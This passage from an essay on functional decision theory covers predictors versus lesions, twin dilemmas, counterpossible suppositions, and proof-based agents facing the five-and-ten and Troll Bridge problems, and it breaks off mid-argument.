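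Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take two, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A designer can give a brown-eyed agent a program that takes both boxes, and the predictor will still fill box B. This breaks the correlation between the prediction and the agent's action, because the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's program. If the predictor instead infers what the program is like from the agent's behaviour, a different program will lead her to a different prediction. The correlation then remains, even if she never works out which function the program computes.

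Yudkowsky and Soares recount a similar argument that Yudkowsky made earlier. Suppose a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. One would make her take only one box in Newcomb's problem and would take effect before the predictor makes its forecast. The other would stop her from smoking in the smoking lesion problem. She would sign the first because it would change the forecast, and refuse the second because it would not change whether she has the lesion. Her preferences distinguish predictors from lesions without any theory of what counts as a model.

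An advantage of this approach is that an experimenter could run the test. She could build 1,000 robots, give each a program at random and send them to the predictor. The test could also distinguish the two stories about the despot. If she changed how some citizens make decisions before anyone developed the lesion, the surgeon would operate on different people, but a natural disease would strike the same people.

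One difficulty is that the criterion's answer depends on when the imagined choice takes place. In the case with 100 earlier rounds, a program installed before round 1 affects the forecast for round 101, but one installed on the morning of round 101 does not. An FDT agent supposes that the program she has had all along gives a different output, so she isn't imagining an installation on any date.

The criterion also has trouble with twins. Suppose two robots, Ann and Beth, already contain the same program. If a designer gives Ann a new program that defects, Beth still has the old one, so their choices are no longer correlated. If we extend the criterion from predictors to other players, Ann should therefore treat Beth's choice as independent of hers. Ann would then defect, Beth would defect by the same reasoning, and each would get $1,000. The designer could avoid this by choosing one program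 for both robots, but he would then have already decided that their choices depend on the same function, which is what the criterion was supposed to determine.

### Two ways to intervene on a policy

The mechanised graphs of MacDermott and colleagues help explain why predictors and twins differ here. An ordinary causal graph for Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision, the prediction and the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each of these, representing the mechanism that sets its probabilities given the nodes it directly depends on. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. The predictor studies how the agent decides, so an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, and another runs from that mechanism to the prediction.

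MacDermott and colleagues then redefine FDT as choosing the decision rule d̃ that maximises E(U | do(D̃ = d̃)), where U is utility and D̃ is the node for the rule. In Newcomb's problem, intervening on D̃ changes both the act and the prediction, so the agent takes one box. A version of CDT that intervenes on the rule would also take one box, because the arrow from the rule to the prediction is an ordinary causal arrow. Researchers could in principle detect this causal effect by randomly assigning rules to agents similar to the one choosing.

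If the two agents in the twin dilemma get their policies from the same source code, as when a computer compiles one program twice, an intervention on one agent's policy could mean two things. A physical intervention changes the result of compiling her copy and leaves her twin's alone. A logical intervention changes how the code compiles wherever it occurs, so the twin's policy changes too. Only the logical intervention gives the agent a reason to cooperate. CDT uses physical interventions, so it would still defect even if it intervened on policies instead of acts.

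When a predictor examines an agent before forecasting her choice, Pearl's methods can show that the forecast depends on the agent's rule, but they can't show that one twin's policy depends on the other's in the way FDT requires. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has "an epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of a logical intervention. They think a solution would need something like a formal theory of logical causality. Soares and Fallenstein had already remarked in 2015 that it was not obvious how graphical world-models could capture certain decision problems.

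They also suggest that an agent could avoid this problem by conditioning on her decision rule, treating it as evidence, instead of intervening on it. Conditioning requires only observations of how similar agents fare, and it still favours cooperation with a twin. They call this updateless EDT and think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT may be good enough in practice, but someone who adopts it can no longer distinguish a predictor from a lesion that influences her rule, and that distinction was one of the main reasons to prefer FDT to EDT.

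### From a lesion to a simulation

MacAskill also argues that FDT cannot draw a sharp line between a statistical regularity and an agent's prediction. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* starts with a physical process S, like the smoking lesion, that tends both to make people take one box and to cause money to be in box B. FDT treats S as a mere statistical regularity and prescribes taking both boxes. Now suppose that S affects the box through another agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make someone a one-boxer, and puts the money in. MacAskill assumes that FDT's defenders will now want to take one box, and he finds it arbitrary that adding an agent should matter so much. There are also intermediate cases, such as an agent who only partly understands what he is doing when he fills the box.

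MacAskill then describes a series of Newcomb problems in which S gradually becomes more complicated and more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change in its physical makeup would switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. He finds this very implausible.

FDT's defenders can reject the assumption about the agent who looks at S. If S resembles a lesion, no output of the chooser's function would have changed it, so she should take both boxes whether the money arrives through a pipe or through an inspector who reads S. If S is instead the part of her brain that carries out her decision function, the money depends on that function with or without an inspector. The inspector's sophistication matters only if it affects whether his forecast would have been different had her function's output been different.

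The series of small changes to S is harder to dismiss. One reply is that dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the probability that box B follows the output of the agent's function, full for "one box" and empty for "two boxes". Otherwise, something unrelated to the function fills the box with probability p. Then:

One-boxing: d × $1,000,000 + (1 − d) × p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − d) × p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

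One-boxing is better when d is greater than 0.001. If the predictor tosses a fair coin whenever she isn't following the function, this threshold matches the 50.05% accuracy needed in the original problem. The advice still switches at a precise point, but very little is at stake there. On average, one-boxing loses $100 when d is 0.0009 and gains $100 when d is 0.0011. Demski replies to MacAskill that expected utility theory in general always prescribes an option worth 1 over an option worth 0.999, and that a tiny change can reverse their order.

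This works for some series. For example, a predictor could use a random device to decide whether to consult the agent's passport or run a perfect simulation. As the chance of a simulation gradually increased, d would rise smoothly from 0 to 1.

But MacAskill's series could consist of deterministic processes that the agent understands completely. At each step, it then seems that the money either would or would not have changed if the output had been different. If so, d jumps from 0 to 1, and taking one box goes from costing $1,000 to gaining $999,000. A defender could make this change gradual by counting how many similar agents each version of S would track, but the result would depend on which agents she counted as similar.

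A jump like this isn't absurd in itself, because CDT's advice can also change abruptly. A tiny gap in a wire can determine whether pressing a switch sets off an alarm, and so whether CDT recommends pressing it. Demski draws much the same comparison with small changes in causal structure. But we know how to test a wire, and nobody has a comparable test for the step at which S begins to depend on the agent's function. The argument therefore shows that FDT needs a criterion that applies to the intermediate cases, though not that its advice would be wrong at any particular step. Neither sharing a function nor containing an accurate model of it is precise enough to be that criterion.

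### How likely must a shared function be?

Even without such a criterion, an agent may be able to judge whether dependence is likely enough to affect her choice. Suppose Ann plays the twin dilemma against a stranger. With probability s, the stranger shares her function and will do whatever she does. Otherwise the stranger acts independently and cooperates with probability c. When Ann intervenes on her function, she gets:

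Cooperating: s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × c × $1,000,000

Defecting: $1,000 + (1 − s) × c × $1,000,000

The terms containing c cancel, so she doesn't need to know how likely independent strangers are to cooperate. Cooperating raises her expected payoff by s × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive when s exceeds 0.001. If s is 0.01, the increase is $9,000.

The threshold is so low because the other player's cooperation is worth 1,000 times as much to Ann as the reward for defecting. Suppose instead that mutual cooperation pays $3,000 each and mutual defection $1,000 each, while a lone defector gets $4,000 and a lone cooperator nothing. Defecting still gains Ann $1,000 whatever the other player does, but the other player's cooperation is now worth only $3,000 to her, so she should cooperate only if s is above one third.

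The calculation also assumes that a stranger who doesn't share the function acts independently of it. If the stranger has probability t of doing the opposite of whatever Ann's function outputs, like the program with a swap at the end, cooperating is better only when s − t is above 0.001. Such strangers are presumably rare, but Ann can't ignore them when the case for cooperating depends on a probability of about one in a thousand.

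The number s could be Ann's confidence that a particular opponent shares her function. For example, she may have some evidence that Beth learned decision theory from the same book and be 30% sure that they now reason alike. It could also be a frequency, such as the proportion of players in a tournament who share her function, or a measure of how reliable the link is. If Beth certainly runs the same program but a fault replaces its output with a random choice 10% of the time, s is 0.9. The calculation is the same in each case, but Ann needs different evidence to estimate s.

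If s is a frequency, Ann could estimate it by examining a random sample of players, but the sample would have to be large. To be 95% confident that s is below 0.001, she would need to examine about 3,000 players and find none who shares her function. She would also need to be able to recognize her own function in other players, which requires the missing criterion.

How often Ann and a particular opponent have made the same choice can be a very misleading guide to s. Two people who each cooperate 95% of the time, independently, will agree in 90.5% of their games. A better test would give both players many problems with varied payoffs and check whether they change their answers at the same points. Two people who always cooperate would never change their answers, so their agreement would be poor evidence of shared reasoning. If Ann and Beth matched across hundreds of hard problems, Ann could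 reasonably raise her estimate of s. They might still differ on the problem in front of them, for example if Beth has a false belief about who her opponent is.

MacDermott and colleagues describe how agents could gather the information that other decision theories need, by observing similar agents or randomly assigning rules to them. Neither method measures s in the twin dilemma. Observation would show a perfect correlation between exact twins, but it could also show a strong correlation between strangers who merely share a gene for cooperativeness, for whom s is 0. If an experimenter randomly assigned Ann a new rule after the twins had formed theirs, Beth's choice would stay the same. The experiment would suggest that s is 0, as it would for the strangers, but FDT requires s to be 1 for exact twins.

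## How can an agent suppose that its function gives an output it cannot give?

Suppose Ann is certain that Beth shares her function, so that s is 1. She still has to compare what she would get if the function output "cooperate" with what she would get if it output "defect". But the function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the value of 6288 + 1048. If the function in fact outputs "cooperate", it can't output "defect", just as 6288 + 1048 can't equal 7337, so Ann has to work out what would follow from something impossible.

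A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part is impossible. The standard theory of conditionals, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, counts "if she had missed the train, she would have been late" as true if she is late in the possible worlds most like ours in which she misses it. An impossible "if" part is true in no possible world, so the theory counts every counterpossible as true for lack of a counterexample. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates the problem with the example of Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if he had done it, we would have been surprised, and false that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured, but the standard theory counts both conditionals as true.

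Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, accept this result because it preserves a stronger logic. An FDT agent can't accept it, because equation (4) needs a single expected value for each option. If she is going to take one box, she would find both that taking two boxes would get her $1,000 and that it would get her a billion. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that every version of FDT they know of requires counterpossibles that aren't trivially true.

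Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though it may well be impossible for it to be false. But this comparison helps only an agent who doesn't yet know her output. A mathematician who has neither a proof nor a disproof can give the conjecture's falsehood some probability and condition on it. An agent who is certain that her function outputs "one box" gives "two boxes" a probability of 0, so conditioning on "two boxes" with the usual formula would require her to divide 0 by 0.

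### Imagining a different function

An agent might try to avoid the impossibility by imagining that she ran a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their theory, FDT′, in which the agent does this. She goes through a list of functions and works out how much she would get by running each one in place of her own. She then does whatever the best of them would do. Her own function, d, carries out this search and isn't on the list.

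In Newcomb's problem, the list might contain f<sub>1</sub>, which always takes one box, and f<sub>2</sub>, which always takes both. The predictor has forecast the output of d. If the agent imagines only that f<sub>1</sub> or f<sub>2</sub> replaces d in her own head, the forecast doesn't change, and she takes both boxes for the same reason as a CDT agent. To reach FDT's answer, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts d also expects it to behave like f<sub>1</sub> or f<sub>2</sub>. Since d can behave like only one of them here, she is again supposing that a function gives an output it cannot give.

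This argument assumes that the predictor still examines d. The agent could instead suppose that she had f<sub>1</sub> all along. The predictor would then have examined f<sub>1</sub> and filled the box, and nothing about that is impossible. But this supposition wouldn't help her with a twin, because the twin would still be running d.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, doubts that anyone has a good model for supposing something impossible. His first worry comes from proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives an absurdity. In such proofs, she accepts "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows mathematically from A. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, a principle that logicians call explosion. If an FDT agent's suppositions worked in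 the same way, and its function could not output "two boxes", then supposing that output would imply that box B was both empty and contained $1,000,000.

Schwarz's next worry is that the agent's beliefs would stop obeying the laws of probability. Suppose that she imagines 6288 + 1048 coming to 7337. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since she could hardly calculate anything without them. The axioms entail that the sum is 7336. The laws of probability require her to be at least as confident of whatever the axioms entail as she is of the axioms themselves, so she should be certain of 7336 too. But she has just supposed that it is wrong. (Schwarz notes that this would also undermine an argument for FDT from Joyce's representation theorem, which assumes that suppositions preserve coherent probabilities.)

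He also asks what happens to the function's outputs in other problems. Philosophers have reasonably good theories of how to suppose that an event happened at a particular time, but "FDT outputs this on that input" isn't about any time or place. Suppose Ann can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Carl, a stranger who also follows FDT, can either take $100 or take $1 and have a sponsor give Ann $5,000. Both care only about their own money, and nothing Ann does affects Carl's payoff. FDT should output "$100" in both problems.

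When Ann supposes that her function outputs "$1" in her problem, she has to decide whether it still outputs "$100" in Carl's. If it does, taking the $1 is worth $1 to her, so she takes the $100. If she supposes that Carl's output changes along with hers, she values taking the $1 at $5,001. She then takes it and leaves with only $1, because Carl has no reason not to take his $100. If she assigns probability r to the change carrying over to Carl, she makes this mistake whenever r is above 99/5,000, or just under 2%. Schwarz worries about results like this, in which FDT recommends an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

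Ann could avoid the mistake by holding every other output fixed. But that brings back the input problem, since she could no longer cooperate with a twin whose rain forecast differs slightly from hers.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an online essay, lists five ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. The first keeps the rest of arithmetic in place, but subtracting the same numbers from both sides soon gives 0 ≠ 0. In the second, addition has an exception for that one pair of numbers, so 1 + 6288 + 1047 is still 7336. In the other three, the plus sign stands for another operation, "1048" names a different number, or the digits to the right of the equals sign are in base 16. Making an exception for one pair is like changing Ann's output but not Carl's, while replacing addition with another operation is more like changing both. The supposition doesn't determine which of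 these the agent should imagine.

### Kocurek's first claim: the supposition is usually possible

In a paper for the 2024 Amsterdam Colloquium, Kocurek replies to these worries with two claims. The first is that FDT needs counterpossibles only under a strong assumption that people rarely satisfy. This claim depends on an ambiguity in phrases like "my decision function". Suppose Ann's favourite number is 7. Her favourite number could have been 8, because her tastes could have been different, but 7 could not have been 8. "7" is a rigid term, which means that it picks out the same thing in every possible world. "Ann's favourite number" is non-rigid, because it picks out whatever number she likes best in each world.

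If "my decision function" is rigid, it names the function Ann actually uses, and that function can't have a different output. If it is non-rigid, it names whatever function she uses in each world. "My decision function outputs 'two boxes'" is then false but possible, because she could have been someone who decides differently. Kocurek thinks this reading is arguably enough to give the verdicts FDT's defenders want in three standard cases: taking one box in Newcomb's problem, smoking despite the lesion, and staying in Damascus.

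In the twin dilemma, which isn't one of those three cases, the non-rigid reading has the same problem as FDT′. If Ann had used another function, perhaps because of a different teacher, Beth might still have used the old one.

On the non-rigid reading, the agent must also be careful about why it supposes its function would have been different. Suppose a robot is choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Its makers probably wouldn't have written a program that takes the $1 unless they knew of some advantage in taking it. If the robot assumes that advantage when it considers taking the $1, it may take the $1, as an EDT agent might. To avoid this, it has to suppose that its program is different without also supposing that there was a good reason to write it that way.

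The impossibility returns under an assumption Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. An agent satisfies it if she is certain that she would still use her actual function, whether she supposes that whichever function she uses outputs a or that her actual function outputs a. Given some modest further assumptions, such as that a supposed statement gets probability 1, the rigid and non-rigid readings then give the same probabilities, and both involve supposing something impossible. To suppose a different output, such an agent considers an impossible world where her own function gives that output, rather than a possible world where she uses another function. Kocurek notes that this violates the philosopher Daniel Nolan's principle that any possible world is more like ours than any impossible one.

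Kocurek allows that a few people might satisfy the assumption. One might have learned her decision function from years of therapy or a series of brain scans. Another might be a decision theorist so convinced of her theory that she is certain she would follow whatever it recommended. He thinks the assumption may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code, which were the original motivation for FDT.

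Reading one's source code doesn't seem to be enough, however. Someone who knows that she caught the train can still suppose that she missed it. Similarly, a program that knows its own code can suppose that it takes both boxes and conclude that its code would have been different. It satisfies Counterfactual Robustness only if it keeps its code fixed when it supposes this. FDT does keep the code fixed, but Schwarz complained that its proponents hadn't explained why. The twin dilemma suggests a reason, because only a change in the output of the function the twins share is sure to change Beth's choice too.

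### Kocurek's second claim: impossible suppositions can have probabilities

Kocurek's second claim is that the problem can be solved even for agents who are certain which function they run. He starts with Schwarz's worry about probability. If an agent supposes that a statement A and its negation are both true, it seems she must give each a probability of 1, but their probabilities should add up to 1.

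Kocurek argues that this worry comes from confusing the agent's "not" with the theorist's. An intuitionist is a logician who doesn't accept that "A or not A" is true for every statement A, so she may be less than certain of it for a particular A. A theorist describing her beliefs can still divide the scenarios she considers into those where A is true and those where it isn't, and the probabilities of the two groups will add up to 1. Kocurek therefore uses two symbols. ¬A is a sentence in the agent's vocabulary, while −A covers all the scenarios in which A isn't true, as the theorist counts them. An agent who supposes that A and ¬A are both true gives probability 1 to each of them and 0 to −A, so the probabilities of A and −A still add up to 1.

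An FDT agent can use this to imagine taking both boxes. In every scenario she considers, her function outputs "two boxes" and the axioms of arithmetic are true. She gives 99% probability to the scenarios where box B is empty and 1% to those where it is full. These probabilities are coherent and make two-boxing worth $11,000. But the axioms and the definition of her function together entail that it outputs "one box", so she has to accept the axioms without drawing that conclusion. She also has to keep the inference from her output to the predictor's forecast. Kocurek's distinction shows that her beliefs can be coherent after she gives up some inferences, but she still has to decide which ones.

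### Impossible worlds, mathematical nodes and changes of meaning

Kocurek lists three families of theories that could guide that decision. One adds impossible worlds to the standard theory. A counterpossible is then true if its "then" part holds in the most similar worlds, possible or not, where its "if" part holds. Huang and Wen, who recently developed a version of this approach, think it is a mistake to treat all impossible worlds alike. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but people can reason by ordinary logic about gold with atomic number 50 and conclude that it would still be a metal. Huang and Wen put worlds with such gold in an intermediate group where classical logic holds. In the remaining impossible worlds, "A" can be true while "A or B" is false.

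Their models include a selection function, which picks the worlds that matter for each "if" part. In the stronger of their two systems, it must pick at least one world, so no conditional is true merely because there are no worlds to check, and this prevents explosion. A world where 6288 + 1048 is 7337 could belong to their intermediate group if an axiom of arithmetic failed there, because it would then contain no contradiction. An FDT agent would still need to know which axiom to give up, and her choice of axiom could affect what her function outputs in other problems, such as Carl's.

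Another family extends causal models with nodes for mathematical facts, as equation (4) does. An intervention changes only what lies downstream, so the agent never derives all the consequences of her supposition, and there is no explosion. Each variable in the graph still has exactly one value in each scenario, so the probabilities remain coherent even if the axioms of arithmetic have their own node and it keeps its value. The graph can also represent either answer to Schwarz's question about linked problems, since Carl's output can change with Ann's if an arrow runs from her node to his, and stays the same if no path of arrows connects them.

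The third family interprets a counterpossible by changing what its words mean. Someone can consider what would follow if Pluto were a planet by using "planet" in its older sense, and conclude that there would be nine planets. Kocurek favours this approach because people are already good at reasoning about alternative interpretations. The agent looks for combinations of an interpretation and a world that make the "if" part true, and checks whether the "then" part is also true in them. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak showed that, for a simple language of conditionals, this approach produces the same logic as impossible worlds.

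It is less clear how this would help an FDT agent, since using the word "FDT" differently doesn't empty box B. Kocurek's method allows the world to change along with the interpretation, but the agent would need to know that a different output comes with a different forecast, which is the dependence she was trying to work out. Kocurek accepts that context determines which interpretations are reasonable, and that the problem in a sense remains.

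Only the causal models directly yield numbers for equation (4), as in the worked example of Newcomb's problem. The other two approaches specify which conditionals are true. They could also yield expected values, given a rule for assigning probabilities to impossible worlds or to interpretations. Kocurek doubts that a single graph or similarity ordering would work in every case. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs or orderings earn them the most utility in typical situations.

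*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes deriving the graph from an agent's uncertainty about mathematics. For example, Yudkowsky imagines calculators on Mars and Venus that compute the same product. Their displays are correlated only for someone who doesn't yet know the product, which suggests drawing arrows from the product to both displays.

An agent can find such patterns only among facts she doesn't already know, so she may need to return to an earlier state of ignorance. The post suggests using the early stages of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Another suggestion, which doesn't require ignorance, is to treat two facts as connected if a proof of one would help prove the other. These ideas are still sketches, and different graphs can fit the same pattern of probabilities but give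 different results under intervention. The hope is that a rich enough set of facts will usually rule out the wrong graphs. The post also acknowledges that FDT would still involve impossible suppositions.

### Proposals that avoid impossible suppositions

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to use explosion to identify the action FDT recommends. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then anything can be proved from the supposition that it recommends taking two, including absurdities such as 0 = 1, which don't follow from the true supposition. An agent who could identify and discard every supposition "contaminated" by such absurdities would be left with the action FDT recommends.

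The essay gives reasons to doubt that this will work. Nobody has written FDT as a formal system in which to look for such proofs, and failing to find a contradiction doesn't show that there isn't one. More seriously, the test would select whatever the agent was going to do anyway. If a program takes both boxes, supposing that it takes one is contaminated and supposing that it takes both is clean. The test therefore identifies the program's output without comparing what the two outputs would earn, and that comparison was supposed to determine the recommendation.

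Another proposal is to edit a program instead of supposing that it has a different output. It comes from *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, a question posted on LessWrong by reavowed. Let A be the agent's program, which returns 1 for taking one box, and let B be the program that calculates her winnings, which returns 1,000,000. To find out what she would get by taking both boxes, we replace every occurrence of A in B with a program that always returns 0, for taking both, and run the result. The edited program exists and has a definite output, so we don't have to suppose anything impossible.

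Explosion can return if the rules let someone rewrite B before replacing A, as reavowed points out. Since A returns 1, adding c × (A − 1) to B's result changes nothing, whatever number c is. But once 0 replaces A, the added term becomes −c, so one can choose c to get any winnings. To prevent this, reavowed suggests leaving B as written and replacing only the parts that are provably equivalent to A.

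This still replaces too much if programs count as equivalent whenever they return the same value. A part of B that counted the Earth's moons would also return 1, and the edit would remove the Moon. Requiring programs to agree on every input would avoid that, but it would also make Ann's choice depend on a booklet of answers written by tossing coins, if the answers happened to match hers. The edit can also replace too little. If a predictor works from rough notes, B may contain nothing provably equivalent to A, so the edit leaves box B full and the agent takes both boxes. In reavowed's view, deciding what counts as an implementation of the agent's function is a deep problem, but one FDT already faces.

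*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also aims to do without impossible worlds. Its agent first calculates what CDT recommends and its expected payoff. She then looks for parts of the world that match her own decision process, such as a copy or a simulation of her. She works out which pattern of choices would earn her the most if the matching process made the same choices, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. If that pattern's expected payoff is higher than CDT's, she adopts it, and otherwise she follows CDT. She can look for matches by comparing code, by trying many inputs to see whether two processes ever diverge, or by testing a predictor in randomised trials. These methods all use outputs that the processes actually have.

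The comparison with CDT depends on which belief about box B the agent uses. Suppose she knows that a simulation of her determines what is in box B, with 99% accuracy. If she expects to take both boxes, she gives box B a 1% chance of being full. The CDT figure is then $11,000, and she switches to one-boxing for $990,000. But once she expects to take one box, she gives box B a 99% chance of being full. With this belief, the CDT figure for taking both boxes is $991,000, so she switches back. To avoid switching back and forth, she has to calculate the CDT figure using the chance that box B would be full if she were going to take both boxes. If she is certain which program she runs and keeps it fixed, she is again supposing something impossible.

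*Decision Theory but also Ghosts* suggests that the agent may be inside the predictor's calculation without knowing it, and that she doesn't control a fixed function. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she is the simulation, and she wants the real agent to have as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better in expectation by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500, and ordinary CDT recommends it.

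This approach doesn't require the agent to suppose anything impossible, but it does require the predictor's calculation to contain someone who could mistake herself for the agent. If the predictor works from notes on scratch paper, the calculation may not contain anyone like that. The approach also doesn't lead twins to cooperate if each cares only about herself. Even if Ann were unsure whether she was Ann or Beth, her choice would causally affect only one of the two decisions, and she would get $1,000 more by defecting, whichever twin she was.

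## What goes wrong when an agent can prove theorems about itself?

An agent might not need a dependence graph if it could deduce the consequences of each action. Suppose the world is a program U that calculates the agent's payoff, and the agent is a program A that runs inside U and has the source code of both. For each action a, the agent searches for a proof that "if A outputs a, then U returns u", for some payoff u, and it takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe what programs do. Vladimir Slepnev formalized such an agent in 2011, and *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines how it can fail.

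An advantage of this approach is that it can find the agent's copies automatically. In the twin dilemma, U runs A and a second program B, which may be a rewritten version of A. If PA can prove that both give the same output, it can also prove that A gets more by cooperating than by defecting, so A cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has to locate the agent in its environment first, because any proof about the payoff has to locate it.

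### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can prove theorems about itself can get even a very easy choice wrong. Suppose an agent A can take $5 or $10, and a program U returns the amount it takes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a version where A looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A outputs 5, U returns x, and if A outputs 10, U returns y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

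This happens partly because a conditional in PA is true whenever its "if" part is false, just as every counterpossible is true on the standard theory. For example, if A doesn't output 10, then "if A outputs 10, U returns 0" is true.

The other ingredient is Martin Löb's 1955 theorem that if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA will accept that conditional for every P, yet PA can't prove it for every P. For example, when P is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA can prove only if it can also prove 0 = 1.

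The usual proof, which *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) outlines, uses a self-referential sentence S, "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. PA can then also prove that S is provable, and combining this with S gives a proof of P. If P is true whenever it is provable, then P is true if S is provable. This last statement is S itself, so we have proved S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

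In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, U returns 5, and if A outputs 10, U returns 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. If A searches for long enough, it finds this proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A outputs 5.
3. U returns whatever A takes, so U returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. A doesn't output 10, so the second half of P is true as well.
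5. Therefore, if PA proves P, P is true. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, because they rely only on the source code of A and U.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every line of the proof is valid, and PA hasn't proved anything false. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, which is true only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer doesn't help, because the agent makes this mistake only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

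Strictly, an agent with limited time needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to verify results about programs with such limits. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, they verified only that dependence. Their programs play the prisoner's dilemma, where Löb's theorem can help by letting two copies of a program prove that they will cooperate, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had shown for an earlier program.

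Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making $10 the default and $5 the response to a proof. A fairer agent could accept the first proof it finds about the two payoffs and take whichever action is better according to that proof. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10 here, because the correct payoffs are easy to prove. But if we replace U with a program that gives the same results and is much harder to analyse, the correct proof gets longer, while a spurious one can bypass the complicated part of U and stay short, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

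Benson-Tilsen traces the mistake to the agent's knowledge of its own search order. In his model, the agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device for determining whether a sentence has a proof. For each action, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it first checks $5 for taking the $5 and $0 for taking the $10. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 yields $0. The agent would then record $0 for that action and take the $5. So a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would guarantee that it doesn't, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If the agent instead checks $10 first for both actions, it takes the $10.

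### Taking the action one has proved one won't take

Slepnev's agent avoids this mistake with a rule suggested by Vladimir Nesov, often called the chicken rule. Before looking for payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately.

Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 yields $0. PA also proves from the code of U that taking the $10 yields $10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, it never proves the spurious sentence, and the agent takes the $10. The agent never has to use the chicken rule, but having it prevents PA from proving what the agent will do.

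Soares and Fallenstein get the same protection by searching for the best outcomes first. In their example, a blackmailer who can predict the agent perfectly has a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He releases the virus only if he expects the agent to pay. The best outcome is to lose nothing, so the algorithm first looks for a policy that provably leads to that. The agent refuses to pay because refusing provably leads to that outcome, whereas the blackmailer would release the virus if the agent's policy were to pay. If PA ever proved that the agent wouldn't choose some policy, it would also prove that this policy led to the best outcome, and the agent would choose it.

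Benson-Tilsen proved that, for the agents in his model, starting with the best possible payoff for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best choice whatever the payoffs are. The result is strong, but it applies only to agents that know their whole environment, have a halting oracle, and face payoffs that depend only on what they do.

The protection also works only when Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm evaluates its own choice. Suppose it evaluates a different program that always refuses to pay the blackmailer. PA proves that this program never pays, so "if it pays, it loses nothing" is vacuously true. If the algorithm checks paying first, it concludes that paying is the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to say what such a program "would" get by choosing differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

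The algorithm can use a halting oracle because it is meant only to define the best policy, and nobody is expected to run it. Its need for a proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome is more restrictive. If a coin toss affects the payoff, there may be no such proof for any policy. Peano Arithmetic may also be too weak to find the relevant proofs if other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about this one.

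Benson-Tilsen worries that the chicken rule makes an agent sabotage its self-knowledge, and that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. He notes that an agent could avoid spurious proofs by asking what other programs would earn. But it would then no longer work out the consequences of its own output, which is how it recognizes copies of itself.

### Troll Bridge

Even an agent that takes the $10 can draw absurd conclusions about actions it doesn't take. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* gives an example, based on results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and the explosion is worth −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Hardly any mathematician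 thinks PA is inconsistent, so crossing should be safe.

The agent searches for proofs in a way that avoids the five-and-ten problem, and it takes the action with the highest proven payoff. It can then reason like this:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. Wading provably yields 0, so the agent must also have proved that crossing yields something better than −10.
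3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an action the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.
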